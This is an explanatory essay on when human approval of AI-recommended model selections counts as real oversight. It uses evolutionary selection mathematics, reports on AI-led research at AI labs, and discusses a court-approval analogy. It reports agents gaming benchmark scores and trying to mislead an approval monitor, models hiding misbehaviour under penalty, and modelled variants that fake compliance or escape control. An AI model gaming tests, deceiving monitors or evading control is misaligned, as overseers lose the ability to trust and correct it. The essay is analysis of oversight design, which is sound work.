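# When human approval of AI-made selection decisions stops being real oversight

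## Where AI systems choose among AI systems, and where a human signs

In human approval of AI-made selection decisions, an AI system recommends which AI models a developer should keep, train further, copy or run, and a person accepts or rejects the recommendation. This is meant to keep people in charge of what kind of AI systems come next, while software makes comparisons that have become too much work to do by hand. A reviewer can read every recommendation carefully and still produce the same outcome as automatic approval, so diligence alone does not ensure that people stay in charge.

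A sign-off is a person's formal yes or no to a recommendation. A disposition is a stable tendency in how a model behaves, such as honesty or the pursuit of high test scores by any means. A sign-off is *effective approval* if it changes which dispositions become more common among the surviving models, and *nominal approval* if replacing it with an automatic yes would leave the selected dispositions unchanged. Both terms are defined by the sign-off's effects, so a reviewer's good faith does not determine which one applies.

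### What counts as a selection decision

A selection decision gives some AI variants more future copies, training or use than others. A variant is a candidate model, saved state of a model, or agent configuration. An agent is a model with instructions and tools that let it carry out tasks by itself. The selecting AI scores the variants and recommends which to keep.

The clearest case is choosing a checkpoint. During training, a developer saves snapshots of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and later continues from one snapshot and sets the others aside. Choosing a training method or dataset happens earlier and has a wider effect, because it shapes every model the developer then trains with it. With agents, the choice is often which configuration to copy. A company that finds one configuration reliable may start thousands of instances of it and none of the alternative.

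Routers are easier to overlook. A router is a program that passes each incoming request to one of several models, and the people who set it up may think of it mainly as a way to save money. But if it sends more requests to whichever model earned the best ratings, and the developer trains later models on the logs, that model gets more influence over its successors.

### Why such choices act as selection on dispositions

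Evolutionary selection requires candidates that differ, a way to pass on the differences, and some candidates being copied more than others. AI development has all three. Training runs with different data or different random starts can produce models with different tendencies. Copying a model's weights copies its tendencies exactly, and training another model on its outputs can pass on some of them. Selection decisions cause some models to be copied more than others.

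None of this requires anyone to want a particular disposition. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, treats the AI agents inside firms as replicating units under selection for predictive accuracy and profit, and describes the process with the Price equation, an accounting identity from evolutionary theory. For a single group, with traits that pass on unchanged, it reduces to:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

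Here z is a variant's trait value, w is the number of copies it receives, and w̄ is the average number of copies. The average trait value changes by the covariance between z and w, divided by w̄. The equation has no term for anyone's purpose, and Harré points out that a covariance involves no assumption about causes.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 variants and keeps the 500 with the best test scores, using no other criterion. Of the 10,000, 1,000 tend to pursue high scores by any route, including routes the developer would object to. This tendency helps them a little, so 100 of them make the cut, along with 400 of the other 9,000. The share with the tendency rises from 10 percent of the candidates to 20 percent of the survivors. If the survivors become the parents of the next 10,000 and the same advantage holds, the share reaches 36 percent after a second round and 56 percent after a third.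 These figures are the author's own calculation from invented inputs.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study a formal version in which only agents that take the rewarded action reproduce. This growth model matters most for the effect of reviewer error. They warn that a badly designed selection environment can instil undesirable behaviour as effectively as a well-designed one instils good behaviour. They support this with proofs and experiments on small neural networks, but say the experiments do not establish the same mechanism in deployed language models.

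Selection among AI systems also differs from biological selection because a developer can retrain a surviving model and remove a tendency that selection has just made more common. This short form of the Price equation describes only the selection step, so how much of the shift survives later training has to be measured.

### How much of this work AI does now

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic, which announced on 17 September 2026 that its AI model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, as of August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* puts the share below 1 percent in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* starts from 1 percent in March.

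"Leads" means AL4 on a scale that Anthropic took from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy with no human in the loop). At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the measured work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic built the measure from internal work records, including Slack messages.

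OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published eleven days earlier, reported that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Over the previous six months, however, more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention.

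Neither company counted selection decisions, which is the main weakness of both sets of numbers for this question. OpenAI comes closer, because it sorted its agents' output by phase of research, and one phase, "Decide", covers what to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens (the units of text a model produces). This is only limited evidence that people still do the choosing, because a ranking of 500 candidates takes very few tokens, and an agent that analyses the experiments can steer the decision without producing any text classed as "Decide".

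Agent hours have a similar problem, because agents can run for a long time while depending heavily on people. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* summarises an internal Anthropic study from October 2026, which found that by August, agents directed by individual employees worked six times as many hours as those employees. The same agents spent around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input.

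The laboratories reported all of these figures about themselves. The newest outside check is by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which published its results on 5 November 2026 after about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR found that people controlled the process and that AI contributed largely as a research assistant.

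KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also thought Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration. So a laboratory's published account can understate acceleration as well as overstate it. Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the researchers had found most informative.

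### An experiment in which AI systems did the choosing

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, shows the steps by which one AI system comes to pick another's training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner took ten alignment failures, which are ways models misbehave against their developers' wishes, such as deception and sycophancy. For each failure, they set five agents, all running on the model Claude Opus 4.8, to work in parallel to find a training method that would reduce it.

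Each agent repeats a cycle. It reads a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, ranks a few candidate methods, and writes up the one it ranks highest. It then trains a small target model for about 30 minutes on one chip and submits the trained model to a separate evaluator. For each of three to five benchmarks, the evaluator computes what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method has closed. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closes none of the gap on even one benchmark scores zero. A method that clearly damages general ability is excluded whatever its safety score. The search runs for up to 48 hours.

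This setup has all the ingredients of selection, with training methods as the variants. Agents post their code with their results, and others extend the code that scored well. When Chen and colleagues removed this shared forum, the share of the gap closed on sycophancy fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent, although they compared only single runs and call the result suggestive. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods trained the target model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The researchers attribute this convergence to the dominant literature.

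People chose the failures and the benchmarks and wrote the rules, but they did not approve each method. A monitor, also a Claude Opus 4.8 model, read each method's code and had to approve it before training could start. Another monitor compared the code with the agent's write-up. The agents produced 1,601 methods, which Chen and colleagues note is far more than a person could inspect by rerunning them.

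The selected methods worked, at least on what the researchers could measure. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The best methods also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced human researchers on the seven failures for which those researchers made proposals. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards because the highest score partly reflects luck.

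Some of the agents' reasoning shows that they had worked this out. An AI monitor run afterward flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten it built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approves proposals (some cases fit more than one category). Only one flagged attempt, a lucky rerun, reached the top three of its leaderboard, and none became a reported method. The count includes only the cheating that the AI monitor caught, and the researchers add that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection.

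In a smaller trial that was closer to production, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, chose training data to improve an early checkpoint of a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best scored 65 percent on an automated behavioural audit. The version that Anthropic released after full alignment training, which did not come from this trial, scored 72 percent.

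### Who signs, on the record

According to the public record, people still make the largest decisions. OpenAI states that people choose its research priorities and which ideas to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. It does not report how often those people departed from what their agents' analysis favoured, which would be the best evidence of whether their approval was effective.

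Human restrictions on one OpenAI model coincided with a measurable shift in what the company trained. On 7 August 2026, after preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI confined the model to more secure research environments. In the training workloads OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent the following week, while the allocation to other model classes rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline. OpenAI considers this consistent with substitution. A restriction of this kind gives other models more training, so its effect on dispositions depends on what those models are like.

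The evidence behind such decisions can also be weaker than a reader would assume from the signature. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had to judge whether its models could automate research. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy to be informative so, according to METR's review, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, citing the sample size and the framing of the questions, among other problems. METR found these weaknesses even though people had made the judgement themselves, without an AI selecting for them. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning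 threshold.

Everything beyond this is projection. OpenAI aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. METR sees some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role at Anthropic. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated alignment research could produce compelling results with errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no AI system sabotages the work. Their argument concerns tasks that are hard to supervise, whereas the ten failures in the experiment by Chen and colleagues had benchmarks because they are easier to supervise. A monthly process in which an AI system selects among thousands of models and one person signs off is also hypothetical, though its parts exist.

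### Four places to sign

Each month, the hypothetical developer's selecting AI scores 10,000 variants and recommends the top 500. One reviewer has 100 hours a month to check these, or 12 minutes each, and approves 485. Of the 9,515 variants rejected, the selecting AI removed 9,500 and the reviewer 15 (author's calculations). We can't tell from the 97 percent approval rate alone whether the selecting AI is very good or the reviewer has stopped examining the recommendations.

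The reviewer in this example signs variant by variant, but a person could sign at other points.

A person could approve the scoring rule, which sets what the selecting AI measures and what disqualifies a variant, before any scoring begins. This one decision affects all 10,000 candidates. Chen and colleagues had humans make this choice, and it mattered, because when their agents optimised for a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalise. However, it is difficult for the person signing to foresee what the rule will reward.

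A person could accept or refuse the shortlist of 500 as a batch. Some facts are visible only when the shortlist is viewed as a whole, for instance that nearly all of the 500 come from the same training method. But refusing the batch throws away a month's work, which will make a reviewer reluctant to do it.

When a reviewer approves each variant individually, they see one candidate at a time, with the selecting AI's reasons for recommending it. They never see the 9,500 variants the AI dropped, so they can reject a variant but cannot bring back a better one.

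Before a model's final release to users, a person can spend days deciding whether to approve it, and OpenAI's account includes this decision among the points where humans have authority. By then the developer may already have copied the model internally or trained other models on its outputs. Refusing the release keeps the model from the public, but it does not remove the traits that models derived from it already have.

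## How much a yes-or-no approval can change what is selected

### Replacing every answer with yes

A sign-off is effective if its results differ from those of an automatic yes, and nominal if they don't. For the hypothetical developer, this means comparing the dispositions of the 485 approved variants with those of the full shortlist of 500. If a reviewer rejects 15 variants at random, the approval is still nominal, because the remaining 485 have, on average, the same dispositions as the 500. Rejecting 15 variants for untidy documentation is also nominal unless untidy documentation is correlated with some disposition, in which case the sign-off is effective for that disposition but can still be nominal for others.

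The comparison also depends on how long the automatic yes replaces the reviewer. Over one month, the shortlist is already fixed, so only the 15 rejections would change. If the replacement is permanent, the selecting AI, or the staff who maintain it, may start recommending variants that they used to hold back. A reviewer who rejects almost nothing could therefore have little effect over one month but a large effect over several years. The one-month effect is easier to determine because it can be calculated from the number of rejections.

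### The Price equation for an approval

The full Price equation, which Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives in a few lines, adds a second term to the short form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

As before, z is a variant's trait value and w is the number of copies it receives. Δz is the difference in trait value between a variant and its average descendant, and E is the average over all candidates. The average trait changes because some candidates leave more copies than others (the selection term) and because descendants differ from their parents (the transmission term). The transmission term gives more weight to parents that leave more descendants, and Frank describes it as covering everything beyond selection. The equation is exact, and the trait can be anything measurable. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large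 Language Models* (2026) proves that the equation also holds when the candidates are recipes for training a model.

With a yes-or-no approval, w can only be 1 or 0. Write a for the answer, so that its average, ā, is the approval rate. The change in the average trait is then

Cov(a, z) / ā

which works out as the average trait of the approved variants minus the average of all the variants reviewed. A little algebra turns this into a more telling form:

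(1 − ā) × (average of the approved − average of the rejected)

A reviewer who approves 97 percent of the AI's selections moves the average by 3 percent of the gap between the approved and rejected averages. A reviewer who is very good at choosing which selections to reject makes that gap wide, but the average still moves by 3 percent of it.

This effect has a ceiling, whatever the disposition. Population geneticists call the variance in relative fitness (a candidate's copies divided by the average number of copies) the "opportunity for selection". *The opportunity for sexual selection and the evolution of non-responsiveness to pesticides* explains that this variance limits how far selection can move the average of any trait, measured in standard deviations. Under a veto, fitness is either zero or one fixed positive value, and the share of candidates lost equals V / (1 + V), where V is this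 variance (Shnol, Ermakova and Kondrashov, 2011, *On the relationship between the load and the variance of relative fitness*). Rejecting 15 of 500 candidates loses 3 percent, so V is about 0.031 and the average can shift by at most the square root of V, or 0.18 standard deviations (author's calculation).

Shnol and colleagues also show that all-or-nothing selection achieves a given variance with the lowest possible loss. A veto is therefore an efficient way to select, and this reviewer has little effect because they made only 15 rejections.

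### A strict first stage and a lenient second

To reach that ceiling, all 15 rejected variants would need a trait that none of the other 485 had. Most dispositions probably come in degrees. If a trait follows the normal distribution (the bell curve), the relevant quantity is the selection intensity, which is how far the average of the kept candidates lies above the average of all candidates, in standard deviations:

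i = φ(x) / p

Here p is the share kept, x is the cut-off, and φ(x) is the height of the standard normal curve there. Keeping the top 5 percent puts the cut-off 1.64 standard deviations above the average, where the curve's height is 0.103. Dividing by 0.05 gives an intensity of 2.06. Approving 97 percent puts the cut-off 1.88 standard deviations below the average, where the height is 0.068, and dividing by 0.97 gives 0.07.

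These intensities describe the quality by which the chooser ranks the candidates. A disposition moves only to the extent that it goes along with that ranking:

response = i × r

where r is the correlation between the chooser's judgement and the disposition.

Suppose the selecting AI's score has a correlation of 0.034 with a tendency to mislead users. Keeping the top 5 percent then raises the average of that tendency by 2.06 × 0.034, or 0.07 standard deviations. A reviewer whose judgment has a correlation of 1 with the tendency, and who rejects the 15 most misleading variants, lowers the average by 0.07, back to its level before selection. With a more believable correlation of 0.5, the reviewer can offset an AI correlation of only 0.017 (author's calculations).

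A correlation of 0.034 is tiny. The score would account for about 0.1 percent of the variation in the tendency, and most people would see no relationship in a scatter plot of the two.

The table repeats the calculation for stricter reviewers. The last column shows the strongest correlation between the AI's score and a disposition that a perfect reviewer could cancel out.

| Share approved | Rejected out of 500 | Intensity, normal trait | Ceiling, any trait | Correlation offset |
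|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 15 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.034 |
| 90% | 50 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.095 |
| 80% | 100 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 250 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

*Author's calculations. Intensity and ceiling are in standard deviations.*

The calculation treats the AI's score and the disposition as normally distributed, with the disposition rising linearly with the score and varying as much among the 500 as among the 10,000 (which is nearly true when the correlation is this weak). The figures are averages, and with 500 variants, chance alone typically moves the mean by about 0.045 standard deviations, so a shift of 0.07 would barely stand out in a single month.

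The assumption about the shape of the disposition matters least. If the disposition has a long tail of very bad variants, the reviewer can exceed 0.07 but not the ceiling of 0.18, which an AI correlation of 0.09 is enough to match.

Only measurement can establish whether real selection scores have unwanted correlations this large. The closest evidence comes from Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), who, in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the Price equation for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes highly rewarded answers more probable. In their version of the equation, the candidates are a single model's possible answers. They began with a toy system of 8,192 prompt-answer pairs, in which they could compute every term exactly. They kept the reward fixed and varied how common an unrewarded trait was at the start and how strongly it was associated with the quality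 that earned the reward. The trait became more common when the association was positive and less common when it was negative.

They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from a user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the models followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test, because agreeing with the user had coincided with being correct often enough during training.

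The experiment is good evidence for the mechanism, and the change predicted by the Price equation closely matched the measured change. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because a hint that is right half the time is a strong clue when there are four options, and the experiment did not measure how a production score correlates with honesty.

Much of the reviewer's weakness comes from when the process rejects variants. It keeps 4.85 percent overall, and nearly all the rejections happen before the reviewer sees anything. Breeders who select in two stages also have to decide how much to reject at each stage. In an example from *Optimum and Decorrelated Constrained Multistage Linear Phenotypic Selection Indices Theory*, the best way to keep 5 percent overall was to keep 24 percent at one stage and 21 percent of those at the next, with selection intensities of 1.30 and 1.37. That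 split was optimal for one dataset, and both stages served the same breeding goal.

For the hypothetical developer, the split would send 2,400 variants to the reviewer, who would keep about 500. The reviewer's intensity would be roughly 20 times higher, but the time for each variant would fall from 12 minutes to two and a half. On paper, the split would help unless the correlation between the reviewer's judgement and the disposition fell by a factor of almost 20 (author's calculations). But a judgement that takes 12 minutes may be impossible in two and a half, and then the correlation could fall to zero.

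None of this helps if the reviewer relies on the AI's own score. Rejecting the 15 lowest-scoring variants on the shortlist is the same as having the AI keep the top 4.85 percent instead of the top 5. This raises the selection intensity from 2.06 to 2.08 (author's calculation), so the reviewer slightly strengthens selection in the direction the AI already favored.

### What carries over to the next generation

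So far the calculation covers only the survivors. The effect on later models depends on how much of the shift the survivors' descendants keep. Breeders calculate this with the breeder's equation, which *Novel models of trait evolution via an expansion of Lande's fitness function* (2026) restates. Under this equation, the change in the next generation equals the difference that selection made among the parents, multiplied by the trait's heritability, which is the share of the trait's variation that is genetic.

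For AI models, the counterpart is the share of a measured difference that remains after copying and retraining. Copying the weights preserves a real difference in full, but not one that was only luck on the test. Retraining the surviving models, or training new ones on their outputs, may preserve a smaller share. If that share is half, the AI's push and the reviewer's correction both fall from 0.07 to 0.035, so they still cancel and the critical correlation is still 0.034.

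Retraining can also shift a disposition in the same direction in all the models, and the transmission term measures that shift. The reviewer has little influence over it, because it happens with or without the rejections. In the experiments by Soubki and colleagues on arithmetic hints, the transmission term is zero by construction, since a sycophantic answer is sycophantic whichever version of the model produced it. The term is not guaranteed to be zero when a developer chooses among whole models.

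The link between parent and descendant could become very weak if AI systems design their own successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this case. People decide how much computing power each system's descendants get, but they do not control which descendants a system designs, and these may have little in common with their parent after one generation. A system's long-run success in the model depends on how well its whole line of descendants does, which may differ from how well the system itself does. A reviewer who approved a system after examining only that system would then know little about its descendants. This result is theoretical and comes from a simplified model in which AI systems do not communicate, whereas today's developers mostly copy or retrain models that closely resemble their parents.

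Small shifts add up when the link is strong. If the correlation stays at 0.034, every shift carries over in full, and retraining restores the variation each month, a year without correction moves the average by 0.84 standard deviations (author's calculation). These assumptions are generous, and the Price equation does not supply them. As Frank points out, the equation lacks the information needed to follow a population through several rounds, so someone has to measure the covariance again each time.

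### Fifteen rejections and a rare defect

A reviewer's rejections can matter much more when only a few variants are dangerous. Suppose 5 of the 500 recommended variants would sabotage security code under certain conditions. A reviewer who includes all five among the 15 rejections reduces the share of dangerous variants from 1 percent to zero. If the reviewer rejects 15 at random, the expected share stays at 1 percent, and there is an 86 percent chance that all five are approved (author's calculations).

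Both reviewers approve 97 percent of the AI's decisions. One gives effective approval and the other nominal approval, so the approval rate alone does not show rubber-stamping.

Removing the five dangerous variants stays within the ceiling. It moves the average by 0.10 standard deviations, not much more than the 0.07 for a normal trait. But the average is a poor summary if a single saboteur can do serious damage. The harm then depends on whether any saboteurs are left, and a handful of accurate rejections can remove them all.

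A reviewer who rejects 15 of 500 survivors can eliminate a defect only if no more than 15 of them have it. In the earlier example, variants that pursue high scores by any route made up 10 percent of the candidates and 20 percent of the survivors, or 100 of the 500. If all 15 rejections are of such variants, 85 remain among 485, or 17.5 percent, so the reviewer has undone a quarter of the increase. Getting back to 10 percent would take 56 rejections, which would lower the approval rate to 89 percent (author's calculations).

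A reviewer who found 100 bad variants could reject all 100, so 15 is not a limit on rejections. But a reviewer who approved 485 cannot have done much about a disposition that was common on the shortlist. If the disposition was rare, we can't tell from the approval rate whether they did much about it.

If the selecting AI fills the empty places with the next 15 variants in its ranking, and these are dangerous at the same 1 percent rate, the replacements will include 0.15 dangerous variants on average. This adds little risk, provided that somebody reviews them too.

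The favourable case assumes that the reviewer can tell which five variants are dangerous. Dangerous variants that look acceptable would pass, and would then benefit because the reviewer had rejected the more obviously dangerous ones.

### Steering by anticipated rejection

A rarely used veto can still have a large effect if the other side adjusts to it in advance. The best-documented argument for this concerns the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which decides on government requests for surveillance and in nearly all cases hears only the government. From 1979 to 2012 it received 33,900 requests and denied 11.

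Clarke, in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, argues that this 99.97 percent approval rate is not evidence of neglect. Agencies choose which requests to file. Each request takes time and puts their reputation at risk, and after tens of thousands of requests the government's lawyers know what the judges will accept. The judges also often indicate how they plan to rule before a request becomes final, so that the government can amend it. Almost every request that reaches a final ruling should therefore succeed, however strict the court is.

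The record of final rulings may therefore miss most of what the court does. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, notes that in 2013 the government made 1,588 requests for electronic surveillance, of which the court denied none and modified 34, about 2 percent. But according to Clarke, the presiding judge reported that during three months of that year, 24.4 percent of matters involved substantive changes prompted by the court's inquiries or actions. The two counts cover different periods and perhaps different categories. Still, the gap is so wide that the official statistics seem to have left out most of the changes, probably because the government made them before its final application.

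Clarke shows that a near-perfect approval rate is compatible with real scrutiny, but it is equally compatible with none, as he largely concedes. Courts approved 99.93 percent of ordinary wiretap requests between 1968 and 2012, and a critic could call that a rubber stamp too. Much of the evidence for pushback, including the 24.4 percent figure, comes from the judges themselves. Swift (2026), in *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies*, reports that a former chief judge of the court said in March 2026 that its judges frequently make agencies modify their requests. An interviewee in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Has the FISA Court Gone Too Far?* says that most of the scrutiny happens inside the executive branch, before a request reaches the court. The executive branch may be anticipating the court's review, or it may be careful for its own reasons.

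Having a selecting AI anticipate a reviewer's objections is attractive because it changes the AI's scoring, the stricter stage of selection. With 15 rejections, a reviewer with perfect insight can shift the average of a normally distributed disposition by 0.07 standard deviations. If those rejections instead lead the AI to remove an unwanted correlation of 0.034 between its scores and the disposition, the gain is just as large and recurs every month without further rejections. Removing a correlation of 0.2 would shift the average by 0.41 standard deviations, more than any 15 rejections could achieve directly (author's calculations).

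But a selecting AI does not, by default, adjust its recommendations to expected rejections. If its weights, instructions and scoring rule stay the same, it will recommend the same kinds of variants next month, whatever the reviewer did. To change later recommendations, the rejections have to reach whatever sets the scores, either as training data or through staff who revise the rule.

Rejections also need to have consequences for whoever makes the selection. A government lawyer is embarrassed to lose, but an AI with 500 places to fill loses nothing by including 15 bad variants unless its training penalises it for them. The AI also needs enough information to predict the next rejection. The reviewer rejects 180 variants a year and approves 5,820 (author's calculation), but a rejection without a reason leaves the AI to guess which of a variant's thousands of features was the problem. Written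 reasons would help, and so would a draft round like the court's, in which the reviewer comments before the shortlist is final.

Even with all this in place, the AI learns to avoid what the reviewer rejects, which may differ from what is dangerous. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour that was visible in their reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. In Lo and Zhao's own model of human control, real compliance prevails only when penalties are strong enough to deter misbehaviour but not so strong that faking or evasion becomes the better strategy. Increasing the penalty attached to a veto therefore does not always improve oversight.

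If the selecting AI is a language model and a reviewer questions a recommendation in conversation, the AI may withdraw it simply because the reviewer questioned it. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models trained to please human evaluators may treat a challenge as a sign that they were wrong, and give way even when the person is mistaken. A withdrawn recommendation looks like successful steering in the log, but if the AI was only deferring, the scoring has not changed and a good variant may have been lost.

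Once the selecting AI has learned what the reviewer rejects, the rejections stop. A version retrained only on data from recent months then has no examples of what to avoid, because every decision in that data is an approval. A developer who relies on the AI to anticipate rejections would have to keep the old rejections in the training data, and keep a reviewer who can still recognise a bad variant after months without seeing one.

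## How reviewer error decides which dispositions spread

Real reviewers fall somewhere between rejecting exactly the worst variants and rejecting at random. They approve some bad variants and reject some acceptable ones. The catch rate is the share of bad variants that the reviewer rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of acceptable variants that the reviewer rejects. A low catch rate helps variants that make no attempt to behave well, while a high false rejection rate helps variants that only look well behaved.

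### Four types of variant

Lo and Zhao derive this from a small model of human control in which people restrict the copying of AI systems they judge to be self-directed. Every variant belongs to one of four types, which its copies inherit.

A self-directed variant puts all its resources into replicating itself. A compliant variant does something useful for people, which reduces the number of copies it leaves by a fraction c. A display variant is also self-directed, but it gives up a fraction c_D of its copies to look compliant, and in the model it always succeeds. An escape variant gives up a fraction c_E to replicate through channels that people don't control.

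If the reviewer judges a variant to be self-directed, it loses a fraction π of its copies, the replication penalty. The reviewer is wrong with probability ε in both directions, so the catch rate is 1 − ε and the false rejection rate is ε. Let m be the number of copies that a self-directed variant leaves when nobody penalises it. The four types then multiply each round by these factors:

- self-directed: m[1 − (1 − ε)π]
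- compliant: m(1 − c)(1 − επ)
- display: m(1 − c_D)
- escape: m(1 − c_E)

The type with the highest factor eventually outnumbers the others. A display variant can do this if it has a tendency that passes review and leaves more copies as a result, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

For the hypothetical developer, c measures how much less often the selecting AI shortlists a well-behaved variant. In the earlier invented example, 10 percent of the variants that pursue high scores by any route made the shortlist, against 4.4 percent of the others, so c is about 0.56 (author's calculation). Rejecting a variant outright is a penalty of 1. An escape variant could be one that the developer used to train other models before the reviewer saw it.

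### Why the penalty has a lower and an upper limit

With a perfect reviewer and no display or escape, compliance beats self-direction whenever π is greater than c, because getting caught then costs more than behaving well. When the reviewer makes mistakes and the other two types are present, compliance beats all three only if

c / (1 − 2ε + cε) < π < (min{c_D, c_E} − c) / (ε(1 − c))

This is Lo and Zhao's Proposition 7. The left side comes from comparing compliance with self-direction, and the right side from comparing it with display or escape, depending on which of c_D and c_E is smaller. Their example sets c = 0.10, ε = 0.10, c_D = 0.15 and c_E = 0.20, so compliance grows fastest only for penalties between about 0.123 and 0.556. The table gives the dispositions' growth factors, divided by m, for three penalties.

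| Type | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.3 | Penalty 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Display | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Escape | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| *Winner* | self-directed | compliant | display |

The lower limit exists because compliance puts a variant at a disadvantage. Reviewer errors raise the limit from 0.10 to 0.123, because some self-directed variants escape the penalty and some compliant ones lose copies they should have kept.

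The penalty has an upper limit because display and escape variants never incur it, while compliant variants incur it whenever the reviewer misjudges them. At a penalty of 0.9, a compliant variant gives up 10 percent of its copies by complying and loses, on average, another 9 percent of the remainder to the reviewer's mistakes. It would keep more copies by giving up 15 percent to look compliant instead.

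A rejection that leaves a variant with no copies is a penalty of 1, which is above the upper limit. In this example, a reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time and whose rejections are final therefore selects for display over compliance, by 0.85 to 0.81. Compliance beats display at the full penalty only if the error rate is below 5.6 percent, in which case the upper limit no longer matters. Halving the copies of a doubtful variant would be a penalty of 0.5, which is inside the window, but a yes-or-no approval doesn't offer that choice (author's calculations).

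### How much error the model tolerates

A penalty cannot exceed 1, so if the lower limit reaches 1, no penalty can make compliance beat self-direction. Setting the lower limit equal to 1 and solving for the error rate gives

ε = (1 − c) / (2 − c)

With c = 0.10, the breaking point is a reviewer error rate of about 0.47. A reviewer who is right 52 percent of the time does better than a coin toss, but their error rate of 0.48 is still too high to offset the disadvantage of compliance. With c = 0.56, as in the invented example, the breaking point falls to 0.31 (author's calculations).

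Compliance loses to display or escape at a lower error rate than that. The window closes when its two limits meet, which happens at

ε = d / [c(1 − c) + d(2 − c)]

where d is the cost of display or escape, whichever is cheaper, minus the cost of compliance. In Lo and Zhao's example d is 0.05, so the window closes at an error rate of about 0.27. The only penalty left at that point is about 0.21. Beyond it, some other type beats compliance whatever the penalty, although the reviewer is still right more than 70 percent of the time (author's calculations).

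This second breaking point depends heavily on the cost of faking. If display costs 0.11 instead of 0.15, the window closes at an error rate of 0.09. If it costs 0.20, the window stays open up to 0.36, and raising the cost further doesn't widen it because escape then costs less than display. If faking costs no more than complying, there is no window (author's calculations).

Accuracy matters in much the same way when people add copies instead of removing them. Elsewhere in the paper, Lo and Zhao let people reward the variants they judge to be aligned. If s is the probability of judging correctly and B is the reward as a share of a variant's normal copies, selection favours full alignment when (2s − 1)B is at least c. For c = 0.10, a reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time needs a reward of 0.125. One who is right 55 percent of the time would have to double the variant's copies (author's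 calculation). That part of the model has no display variants, so it doesn't show whether rewards would also encourage faking.

All these numbers depend on invented costs. The algebra behind Proposition 7 is short and easy to check, but Lo and Zhao say that their framework's parameters are hard to estimate and that its thresholds are "theoretical conditions rather than quantitative forecasts". They test a related condition, whether selection favours enough alignment for humanity to survive, on 400,000 random combinations of parameters per scenario. It holds in 2.4 percent of them at first and in 36.4 percent once they add a reward of 0.20 for good behaviour. They warn against reading either figure as a probability. They also leave out selection that passes through organisations that build and deploy AI, such as the hypothetical developer.

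### A reviewer who rejects very little

The assumption of equal errors in both directions fits the hypothetical reviewer badly. Someone who wrongly rejected 10 percent of the good variants would turn down far more than 15 of 500. The model is easy to adapt by giving the catch rate, q, and the false rejection rate, f, separate values. Compliance then beats self-direction if

π[q − (1 − c)f] > c

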